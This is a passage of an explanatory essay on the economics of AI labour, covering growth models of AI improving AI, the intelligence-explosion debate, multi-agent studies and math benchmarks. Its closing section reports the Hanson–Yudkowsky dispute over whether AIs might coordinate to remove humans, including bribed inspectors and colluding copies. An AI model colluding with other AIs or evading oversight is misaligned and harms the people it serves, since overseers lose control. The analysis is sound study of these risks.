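It is also a single game, and the result depended on the voting rule. A vote picks the most popular move, which may not be the best one anyone on the team found. The game is therefore better evidence about how poorly large groups of people combine their knowledge than about what thousands of equally skilled copies could do.

### Questions that routine workers cannot answer

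*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models ability as a difference in which questions a worker can usefully answer, not as extra units of labour.

In the model, all questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. A question's distance from that point is d. The closer two questions are, the more similar their answers tend to be.

A routine worker applies existing knowledge, which in this simple setting means guessing that the answer equals the known one. An exact answer is worth 1, and an inaccurate one loses value in proportion to the square of its error. On average, this makes the guess worth

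1 − d/q

where q measures how much error people can tolerate. When d is larger than q, a guess would do more harm than good on average, so the worker declines to answer and contributes zero.

A genius works out the exact answer afresh. This gets harder with distance, so the net value is

1 − ηd²

where η measures the genius's cost of creating new knowledge. Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2 for a human genius. An AI genius can answer the same questions but finds them somewhat harder, with an η of 3.

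| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At a distance of 0.25, a genius contributes 0.875 and a routine worker contributes nothing. Adding a thousand routine workers would not help, because they would all start from the same known answer and make the same guess. Over the whole line, an unlimited supply of routine workers can achieve an average value of only 0.25 per question, while enough human geniuses would achieve about 0.83.

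When geniuses are scarce, a firm should assign them first to the questions where they add the most over a routine worker. With these numbers, those questions are at a distance of 0.25, where routine workers give up. The hardest questions have lower priority because even a genius produces less on them.

Agrawal and colleagues then add AI geniuses in effectively unlimited supply. In the short run, the firm leaves its routine workers where they are, so they lose nothing. AI answers questions that nobody had time for and takes over some of the human geniuses' easier work. The human geniuses move to more distant questions because their lead over AI grows with distance, from about 0.06 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.25 at the greatest distance.

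In the long run, the firm gives each question to whoever adds the most value. Routine workers then lose all their work if the AI's η is no higher than 1/q², which is 16 in this example. AI could therefore have eight times the human geniuses' η and still displace every routine worker. This condition is much weaker than the one Agrawal and colleagues give in their abstract, where they write that this may happen if AI approaches the efficiency of human geniuses. If the AI's η were 20, routine workers would keep only the hardest questions they can handle, those at distances between 0.2 and 0.25.

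This result depends on the assumption that AI's running costs come only from the difficulty of the question. If each AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine worker's, people would keep the questions within about 0.025 of the known answer, where a guess is nearly as good as a genius's answer. Cheap routine workers can therefore still have work alongside much more capable AI, but only on the easiest questions.

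In the model, each new answer is also useful only once. If a genius's answer at a distance of 0.25 became public instead, routine workers could start from it and reach questions out to a distance of 0.5 on that side. A few geniuses would then make many routine workers useful again, much as a scientific discovery gives ordinary engineers something to apply.

*Genius on Demand* assumes that AI geniuses are never better than human ones, so it does not model the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. If the AI's η were 0.5, its answers would be worth 0.875 even at the far end of the line, where a human genius's answers are worth 0.5, and human geniuses would have no advantage anywhere.

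### Experts and the problems they receive

Ability also affects how people and machines divide work within a firm. Economists describe many firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable people try problems first and pass on those they can't solve. This keeps experts from spending their time on easy work.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to such a model. People have the same amount of time but different levels of knowledge, and a person can solve a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Computing power becomes AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. It is so plentiful compared with human time that some agents have no person to work with and must work alone. An agent's price therefore equals what it can produce alone, and a person with the same knowledge earns the same amount.

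Suppose AI agents have a knowledge level of 0.5, which lets them solve half of all problems. A human expert has a level of 0.8 and can handle a referred problem in a tenth of the time an agent spends on a project. Twenty agents refer ten problems, which exactly fills the expert's day. Together they solve 16 of the 20 problems. The agents cost 0.5 each, or 10 in total, so the expert keeps 6. Working alone, the expert would produce 0.8.

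If the agents' level rises to 0.8, the expert has nothing to add to their work and earns 0.8. Adding more agents at the old level would not have had this effect. A seemingly small increase in AI's ability can therefore reduce a top earner's wage to the price of an AI agent's work.

People who know less than the AI gain by referring problems to it. Someone with a knowledge level of 0.4 can approach an output of 0.5 with its help. This gain is much smaller than the expert's in the first case, and such a person may have earned more before, as part of a human expert's team.

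The results differ if AI can advise people but can't complete projects alone. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, autonomous AI raises total output more but widens inequality in labour income, because it favours the most knowledgeable people. AI that can only advise gives more help to people with less knowledge, but total output is lower. In the example, this kind of AI could not work on the expert's team, but it could still help a beginner.

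The expert keeps the gain of 6 because other AI agents are easy to find. *The Turing Valley* (2024), which studies a related model, shows that the person gets the benefit of the partnership when computing power is abundant, while the owners of the machines get it when computing power is scarce. So the number of AI agents affects who gets paid, even when their ability determines what they can do.

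In this model, many weaker agents can also match the total output of fewer, more able ones. Eight agents at a level of 0.5 solve four problems between them, and so do five agents at a level of 0.8. The weaker agents never solve a problem with a difficulty of 0.7, but they can make up for it by solving easier ones. *Genius on Demand* reaches the opposite conclusion because each question has its own value, and a second answer to an easy question doesn't replace an answer to a hard one.

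Whether more minds can replace smarter ones therefore depends largely on whether a firm can skip the hard problems. A laptop repair firm can turn down the hardest repairs and do more of the easier ones, but a drug company whose candidate drug damages the liver has to solve that problem or abandon the drug.

### When a team of AI agents beats one

Researchers can now test some of this directly with AI agents, which are language models that work in repeated steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent.

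They tried four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, a lead agent directed the others. In the remaining two, the agents could discuss the work with each other, and one of these teams also had a leader.

| Type of task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
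|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the best team succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change relative to the single agent was close to zero (−0.3%).

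Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while others look at regulation and operations, and the lead agent combines what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up the recipe for an object, move the materials into place and make it. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, though neither job needed its own agent, and spent part of its budget on messages.

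Teams of weaker models sometimes outperform a single stronger model when the work divides well, as it does in financial analysis. Among single agents, those built on OpenAI's models did best on that task, with an average success rate of about 47%. Anthropic's models averaged 28% as single agents but about 64% in teams under a lead agent. These figures are approximate, because the averages that Kim and colleagues give for each company do not quite match their overall average, but the gap is large.

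Across all the tasks, the underlying model's ability predicted success, but the number of agents alone did not. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This effect is hard to separate from the type of work because there were only six types of task. Web searches were about as hard for single agents as financial analysis, yet teams helped much less with web searches.

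The study's main limitation for economic models is that it fixed the total computing budget, so each extra agent left less for the others. A firm that hires a second worker normally adds that worker's time to what it already has. The study therefore tests whether it helps to divide a given amount of computing among agents, and provides little evidence of what a thousand agents with full budgets could do.

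Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which is an obstacle for such a large team. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. That number keeps growing with the team in some cases and reaches a hard ceiling in others.

Shared errors can put a ceiling on how much evidence more agents provide. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.2, ten agents provide as much evidence as about 3.6 agents with independent errors, and no number of them can provide more than 5 such agents would. Agents built on different models would probably share fewer errors, so a varied team could have a higher ceiling than a team of copies.

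### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of ability, because a computer can check a proof and nobody can get credit for solving an easier problem instead. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. An AI model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

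Five models made one attempt at each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though the same budget bought roughly twice as much work from it, since Astra costs about twice as much per token.

Repeated attempts suggest that the difference of two problems was not luck. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report further runs of Astra in *FrontierMath Erdős*, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every run, Astra solved one of its two original problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three new problems, one in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three. This brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

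More attempts help a lot when each has a reasonable chance of success. If one attempt in three succeeds, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time.

More copies might still help. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve a problem more often than not if it made a hundred attempts, but Adamczewski and Bloom tried none of these problems more than five times. They also didn't run the older models repeatedly, so we can't tell how many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would match one copy of Astra, or whether any number would.

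Having to write proofs in Lean makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model might find the right argument but run out of money before finishing the translation into Lean.

By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems in the set, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Without knowing how many attempts those proofs took, we can't say how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more computing.

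Research also requires finding the right question, which Adamczewski and Bloom note is often harder than solving a stated problem. Their test does not measure this skill. If a model chooses its questions badly, extra copies with the same judgement would not obviously help.

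## Growth when AI workers improve AI

In the growth models so far, AI researchers come from outside the model. Computers get cheaper, or a company buys more copies, and technology improves. But AI researchers can also improve AI itself, because better software lets the same computers run more researchers, faster ones or more capable ones, who then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up without limit or gradually slows down depends partly on which of these three improvements the software brings.

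### Moore's Researchers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky opened with the example of a friend who buys a single bond and spends the interest every year. The friend's income rises once and then stays constant. It would grow exponentially only if the friend kept reinvesting the interest.

Yudkowsky thought Intel's engineers were like the friend with one bond. They used computers to design computers, but he guessed that having machines from ten years in the future would only shorten the doubling time for chips from 18 months to about 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, and could easily afford to.

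He then imagined that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, run as software on the chips they make. He later called this scenario Moore's Researchers. In ordinary history, the speed of computers grows exponentially with time. Yudkowsky's model fits the same record but makes speed grow exponentially with the time that researchers have experienced. If y is experienced time and s is speed, then s = e^y. Researchers who run on these computers experience s years in each calendar year, which gives

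dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, move the y terms to one side, so that e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C depends on the starting point. Rearranging gives

y = −ln(C − t)

As the date t approaches C, the quantity C − t shrinks to zero, and y rises without limit.

The limit date exists because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months of work in nine calendar months, and the 18 after that in four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at each doubling, the limit comes after about 26 months.

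Yudkowsky, who did not expect infinite computing, pointed out that the same method converts any forecast for chips into calendar time. If chips would stagnate for ten years after 2020 in a world of biological engineers, then engineers who began at human speed in 2008 and ran on their own chips would also be stuck for ten years of their own time. But after eight doublings they would be thinking 256 times as fast, so those ten years would take two weeks of calendar time.

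He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it missed the interesting part of the problem, because its minds get faster but not smarter. The scenario also needs sensors, robots and factories to speed up along with the minds. Hanson called the model "extremely stark". He added that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most such loops would not take off.

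### Copies and speed in the same loop

The research equation, dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^φ, shows which loops accelerate. In this section, A stands for the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much thinking. The exponent λ is still the returns to parallel research, and φ is still the returns to past ideas.

A laboratory can use better software to run more copies. The number of researchers then rises in proportion to A, and progress is proportional to A^λ · A^φ, or A^(λ+φ). The laboratory can instead keep the same number of researchers and run them faster. If everything they wait for speeds up as well, progress is proportional to A · A^φ, or A^(1+φ).

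In either case, if the total exponent is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the exponent is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If it is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

| Use of better software | Progress is proportional to | Growth explodes if | Result when λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
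| More copies | A^(λ+φ) | λ + φ > 1 | A^0.8: growth dies down |
| Faster researchers | A^(1+φ) | φ > 0 | A^1.3: growth explodes |

Suppose the first doubling takes a year in both cases. With more copies, each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years. With faster researchers, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 5.3 years.

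Moore's Researchers fits the second row, with φ = 1, because Yudkowsky assumed that a constant population would improve chips by a constant percentage for each year it experienced. Real chip makers needed many more researchers to keep up that pace, but the rough estimates for chips (φ = 0.79 with λ = 1, or φ = 0.90 with λ = 0.5) still meet both conditions.

So human-like copies can produce an explosion without thinking any faster than people. They need a higher φ than faster researchers do if λ is below 1, the same φ if λ is 1, and a lower φ if λ is above 1. If φ is strongly negative, neither loop explodes. At a φ of −0.5, for example, faster researchers make progress in proportion to the square root of A, and copies would need a λ above 1.5 to produce an explosion.

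A laboratory could also use better software to run both more researchers and faster ones. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, growth explodes if software ten times as good is used to run fewer than about four times as many researchers, each more than about 2.5 times as fast.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) includes a model in which part of the AI workforce works on safety or other uses instead of this research. Diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. For example, diverting half of the copies makes the wait 41% longer if λ is 0.5. The diverted share has to keep rising to turn the explosion into steady exponential growth. With the model's central values, it must reach 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

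The condition for speed is easy to meet only on the assumption that experiments speed up as much as thinking does. Better software alone doesn't speed up experiments that much, and for now extra speed costs more than extra copies. Most studies of AI improving AI have therefore modelled extra copies.

### How much software improves per unit of research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. It examines what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

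Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if the same ratio holds at every later step, progress becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

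Outside the toy model, Forethought defines the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. An r above 1 means an explosion, and an r below 1 means a fizzle. In the research equation, a long period of steady growth gives r = λ/(1−φ), which is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. Forethought's threshold is therefore the same as the condition for an explosion from more copies. The earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, has an r of about 0.7, so more copies would lead to a fizzle, but faster researchers would produce an explosion at the same values.

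Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If software takes one month to double when AI first takes over the research, Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 the next three doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the same three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

The estimates of r come from fields in which people did the research:

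| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. Forethought considers the one for image recognition the most relevant, but that estimate's 90% range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought calculated the last estimate itself by dividing the typical yearly improvement in algorithms (28%) by the yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees (roughly 7%), and it warns readers not to rely on the result.

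Forethought then adjusts for what these figures miss. Counting improvements in how people use a trained model, as well as improvements in training, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. This final range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments behind it are informed guesses that move the estimate by about as much as the measurements differ from one another.

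The study also counts a better mind as several ordinary ones. In the toy model, the AIs never become more productive, only cheaper to run, so there are more of them. In the full version, a new capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. Yet Forethought also writes that new capabilities matter much more than efficiency. Counting them as extra researchers is reasonable only if enough ordinary researchers could have produced the same results, because otherwise r leaves out what the better mind adds.

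### More researchers than research can use

These estimates come from research communities that grew more slowly than AI would allow. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. The first AIs able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's, so ten million of them might do the work of only a few thousand people. But more efficient software would soon increase how much work they could do.

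Phil Trammell, now at Epoch AI, doubts that research could use so many researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that a λ below 1 does not fully allow for this limit. It still implies that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test the improvements, usually over several rounds.

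Trammell's model therefore caps effective research at the amount of labour that current methods can use at once. He calls these methods parallelization technology. If less labour than that is available, effective research equals the labour available. Examples of the technology would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The cap rises as the technology improves, and the outcome depends on how quickly it rises.

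The research equation can show the effect. Suppose λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, and the number of copies rises in proportion to A, but the number that can do useful work rises more slowly:

| Useful researchers rise in proportion to | Progress is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A^1.2 | Explosion |
| A^0.9 | A^1.12 | Slower explosion |
| A^0.75 | A | Steady exponential growth |
| A^0.5 | A^0.8 | Growth dies down |

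The first three rows match the three cases that Trammell distinguishes. If the first doubling takes a year, the explosion in the first row reaches its limit in less than eight years, while the one in the second row takes about twelve and a half. A small difference in how well research can be divided up can therefore change a forecast by several years.

Past growth is weak evidence for choosing between the rows. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of ways to use them, so past growth reveals little about the ceiling. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, his model doesn't produce explosive growth either. If software has improved faster, as most of Forethought's estimates suggest, the model may or may not produce it.

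He expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling a good deal, but only once. New copies start out knowing everything the others know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic. It predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring increasing repetition and waste, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

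The ceiling applies to the number of researchers rather than their quality, and Trammell lists ways around it, such as AIs with better judgement about research or more varied ways of thinking. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Faster chips would also help by shortening experiments whose steps must happen in sequence. If Trammell is right, an economic model that represents AI only as more human-like workers becomes less accurate as the number of workers grows.

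Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show the group size beyond which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually learn whether an idea works by training a model with it, which takes chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra copies of AI workers may only make the wait for chips longer.

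In practice, the supply of experiments would not be quite fixed, because more efficient software also lets each experiment use less computing power. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month. If its training software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 200 on the same chips, and the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of copies. But perhaps researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as their biggest training runs. If each of these still takes 1% of the laboratory's chips for a month, the laboratory can run only 100 a month, however efficient its software becomes.

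Forethought expects small experiments to be informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. It could focus on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

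Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give reasons to doubt that small experiments would be enough. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. They also cite evidence that software for training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from methods that help only with more hardware. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would use up those methods and progress would stall.

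The same evidence allows a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more hardware every year. If the supply of hardware were fixed, they would look for other methods, though nobody knows how many exist. One study tried to measure how easily researchers can replace experiments with more thought, but its results were inconclusive.

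Some recent evidence suggests that more capable researchers need less computing power. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

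Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with 2.3 times less computing (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models have therefore recently improved much more in how quickly they reach a good answer than in the quality of their final answers.

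The problems were also easier to test than much real research because they came ready-made, gave quick feedback and fitted on a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecast, the probability of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and the trend is based on less than a year of models.

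Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish a longer run from a larger cluster. In their test, an advantage of two means reaching the same result in half the time on one chip. Two chips would not give the same benefit, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each result before choosing the next. The difference between speed and number applies to equipment as well as to researchers.

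Even with enough chips for experiments, each new generation of AI must be trained, which can take months. Forethought argues that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut training time to a third and still have ten times as much effective computing for a better model. On this view, training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

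### Two conditions instead of one

Forethought's analysis starts when AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before that and rejects the idea that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the usual models imply, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

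AI research in this model consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on AI's tasks, so raising it is equivalent to adding copies. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, so any task can become a bottleneck.

Adding copies without making AI more capable eventually stops helping. If AI can do half of the tasks, an unlimited number of copies would raise research output to about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If it can do nine tenths of them, the limit is about 370 times. Making AI more capable without adding copies also stops helping, because the laboratory has to spread the same copies over more tasks. If the laboratory employs 1,000 people and the available chips supply as much work as 1,000 researchers, the total is only 2,000 researchers'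 worth of work, even if AI learns to do every task.

Growth therefore explodes only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return, like Forethought's r, that must exceed 1. The efficiency condition is a slightly more general form of the condition for copies, λ + φ > 1. The capability condition is new. Tadepalli estimates it using the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation non-profit METR.

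| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Growth explodes in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. This is surprising in light of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because the model incorporates Yudkowsky's objection by requiring better minds, yet the supply of copies is more likely to be the constraint. AI has been learning to do new kinds of research tasks so quickly that there may be too little computing power to do them all.

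The result is only as reliable as the data on efficiency, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. The model also assumes that AI's share of research tasks keeps rising in a regular way and never quite reaches 100%. It covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for experiments could stop an explosion that the model predicts.

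### Signs of the loop in 2026

AI already does a substantial amount of AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that a system able to design its own successor unaided did not yet exist and was not inevitable. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they are not an independent measurement.

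AI's share of research work can rise a long way before research becomes many times faster. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do only 26% of the tasks, even unlimited copies would raise research output to at most about 2.2 times the human level. The comparison with Claude is rough, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead and may need human help with work it does lead.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their general rule is that a 1% improvement in software must speed up further progress by more than 1%, counting every path by which software affects research and holding hardware and human labour fixed. Both explosion conditions are special cases of this rule, with a total exponent of λ + φ for copies and 1 + φ for speed.

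For their estimate, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so over time 1% more research effort has brought about 1% more efficiency.
2. Raising efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index.
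3. To sustain the loop, those 6.5 points have to raise research productivity by a factor of at least 2.7 as well. That is about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

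The real figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster staff do not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may be getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

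Their method measures how much research productivity rises when AI improves, without separating the effects of copies, speed and ability, so AI remains a black box. This helps researchers tell whether the feedback loop is speeding up now. It is less useful for forecasting, because copies, speed and ability would run into different limits.

An acceleration could also end soon after it began if AI improved only some parts of model training and the others became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check. They also think AI's progress at improving algorithms, software and mathematics could accelerate while its progress at the messier work that makes up most of the economy remains much slower.

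## Who gains control

A growth model can forecast the size of an economy of AI workers without specifying who directs them. A million copies might produce the same output whether they work for thousands of rival firms or for a single company. So the single dominant AI that Yudkowsky feared and the many competing projects that Hanson expected can look the same in such a model.

### Selfish agents under shared laws

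In a post of 7 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson explained why he expected an economy full of competing ems or AIs to be peaceful. People evolved ways of bonding in pairs and small groups, but these are of little use among millions of strangers. He thought large-scale cooperation works because people dislike risk and mostly conflict over resources, which fighting destroys. They are also clever enough to build institutions, such as property rights, that enforce mutually beneficial deals. None of this requires affection, so he thought it should work for ems and AIs too.

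He also expected these institutions to protect humans, because ems who exterminated humans would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among ems. In *The Age of Em*, he compares humans to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would endanger legal and financial systems workers rely on, and partly because workers have social ties to retirees.

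Yudkowsky doubted that selfish agents could sustain such a system. He thought that an inherited sense of honour makes people keep agreements even with trading partners, and that without it the economy would collapse or need vastly more policing. In some failed states, he noted, police stop buses to collect bribes. Police without any restraint would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies, unless they expected to extract more from them later. Human minds also can't watch everyone who might betray them, so they must rely on other people's consciences.

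In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. They might have to spend somewhat more on policing, he wrote, but not vastly more. He added in a comment that the extra cost would fall on local dealings, where human bonds help now, and that large-scale cooperation would be just as easy.

A simple example supports him up to a point. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by breaking a contract, and the fine is 1,000. A purely selfish agent keeps the contract if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. A person whose conscience makes cheating feel like a loss of 50 keeps it if the chance is above 5%. Replacing people with selfish agents would double the number of inspections needed, which most economies could afford.

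But the example assumes that inspectors are honest. An agent caught cheating would pay a bribe of up to 1,000 to avoid the fine, and a selfish inspector would take it. Someone then has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person. Yudkowsky's police are an example of this problem. Rival groups can check each other's inspectors, but only if the groups don't conspire, so the cost of policing depends a lot on how easily agents can conspire.

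Even AIs that kept the peace among themselves might leave humans out. Yudkowsky thought this was the weak point in Hanson's position, because it is easier to argue that no AI will get far ahead of the other AIs than that the AIs together won't get far ahead of people. He called it a "trivial coordination problem" for AIs without humane values to remove slow, defenceless humans who contribute nothing. Hanson answered that doing this while keeping the institutions intact would be far from easy. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs would be wholly selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed them to be friendly.

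Yudkowsky's view has some historical support. Colonial settlers in several countries took land from indigenous peoples while keeping fairly secure property rights among themselves. This requires a clear line between insiders and outsiders. Ems would find that line harder to draw than AIs that had never been human, because the first ems would remember being human and retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans. Hanson's argument that humans would be protected is therefore stronger for an economy of ems than for an economy of AIs.

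Hanson also proposed that the law should let people develop AI only if they can pay for the harm it might do, perhaps through insurance. He wanted the same rule for people who raise pit bulls. Insurers who feared large claims would test for dangerous behaviour and slow development where necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a takeover, because no insurer could pay for one and there might be no court left to enforce the claim.

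### When copies act together

Hanson's argument requires many agents who pursue their own interests and keep each other in check. Copies of one mind may not behave like that.

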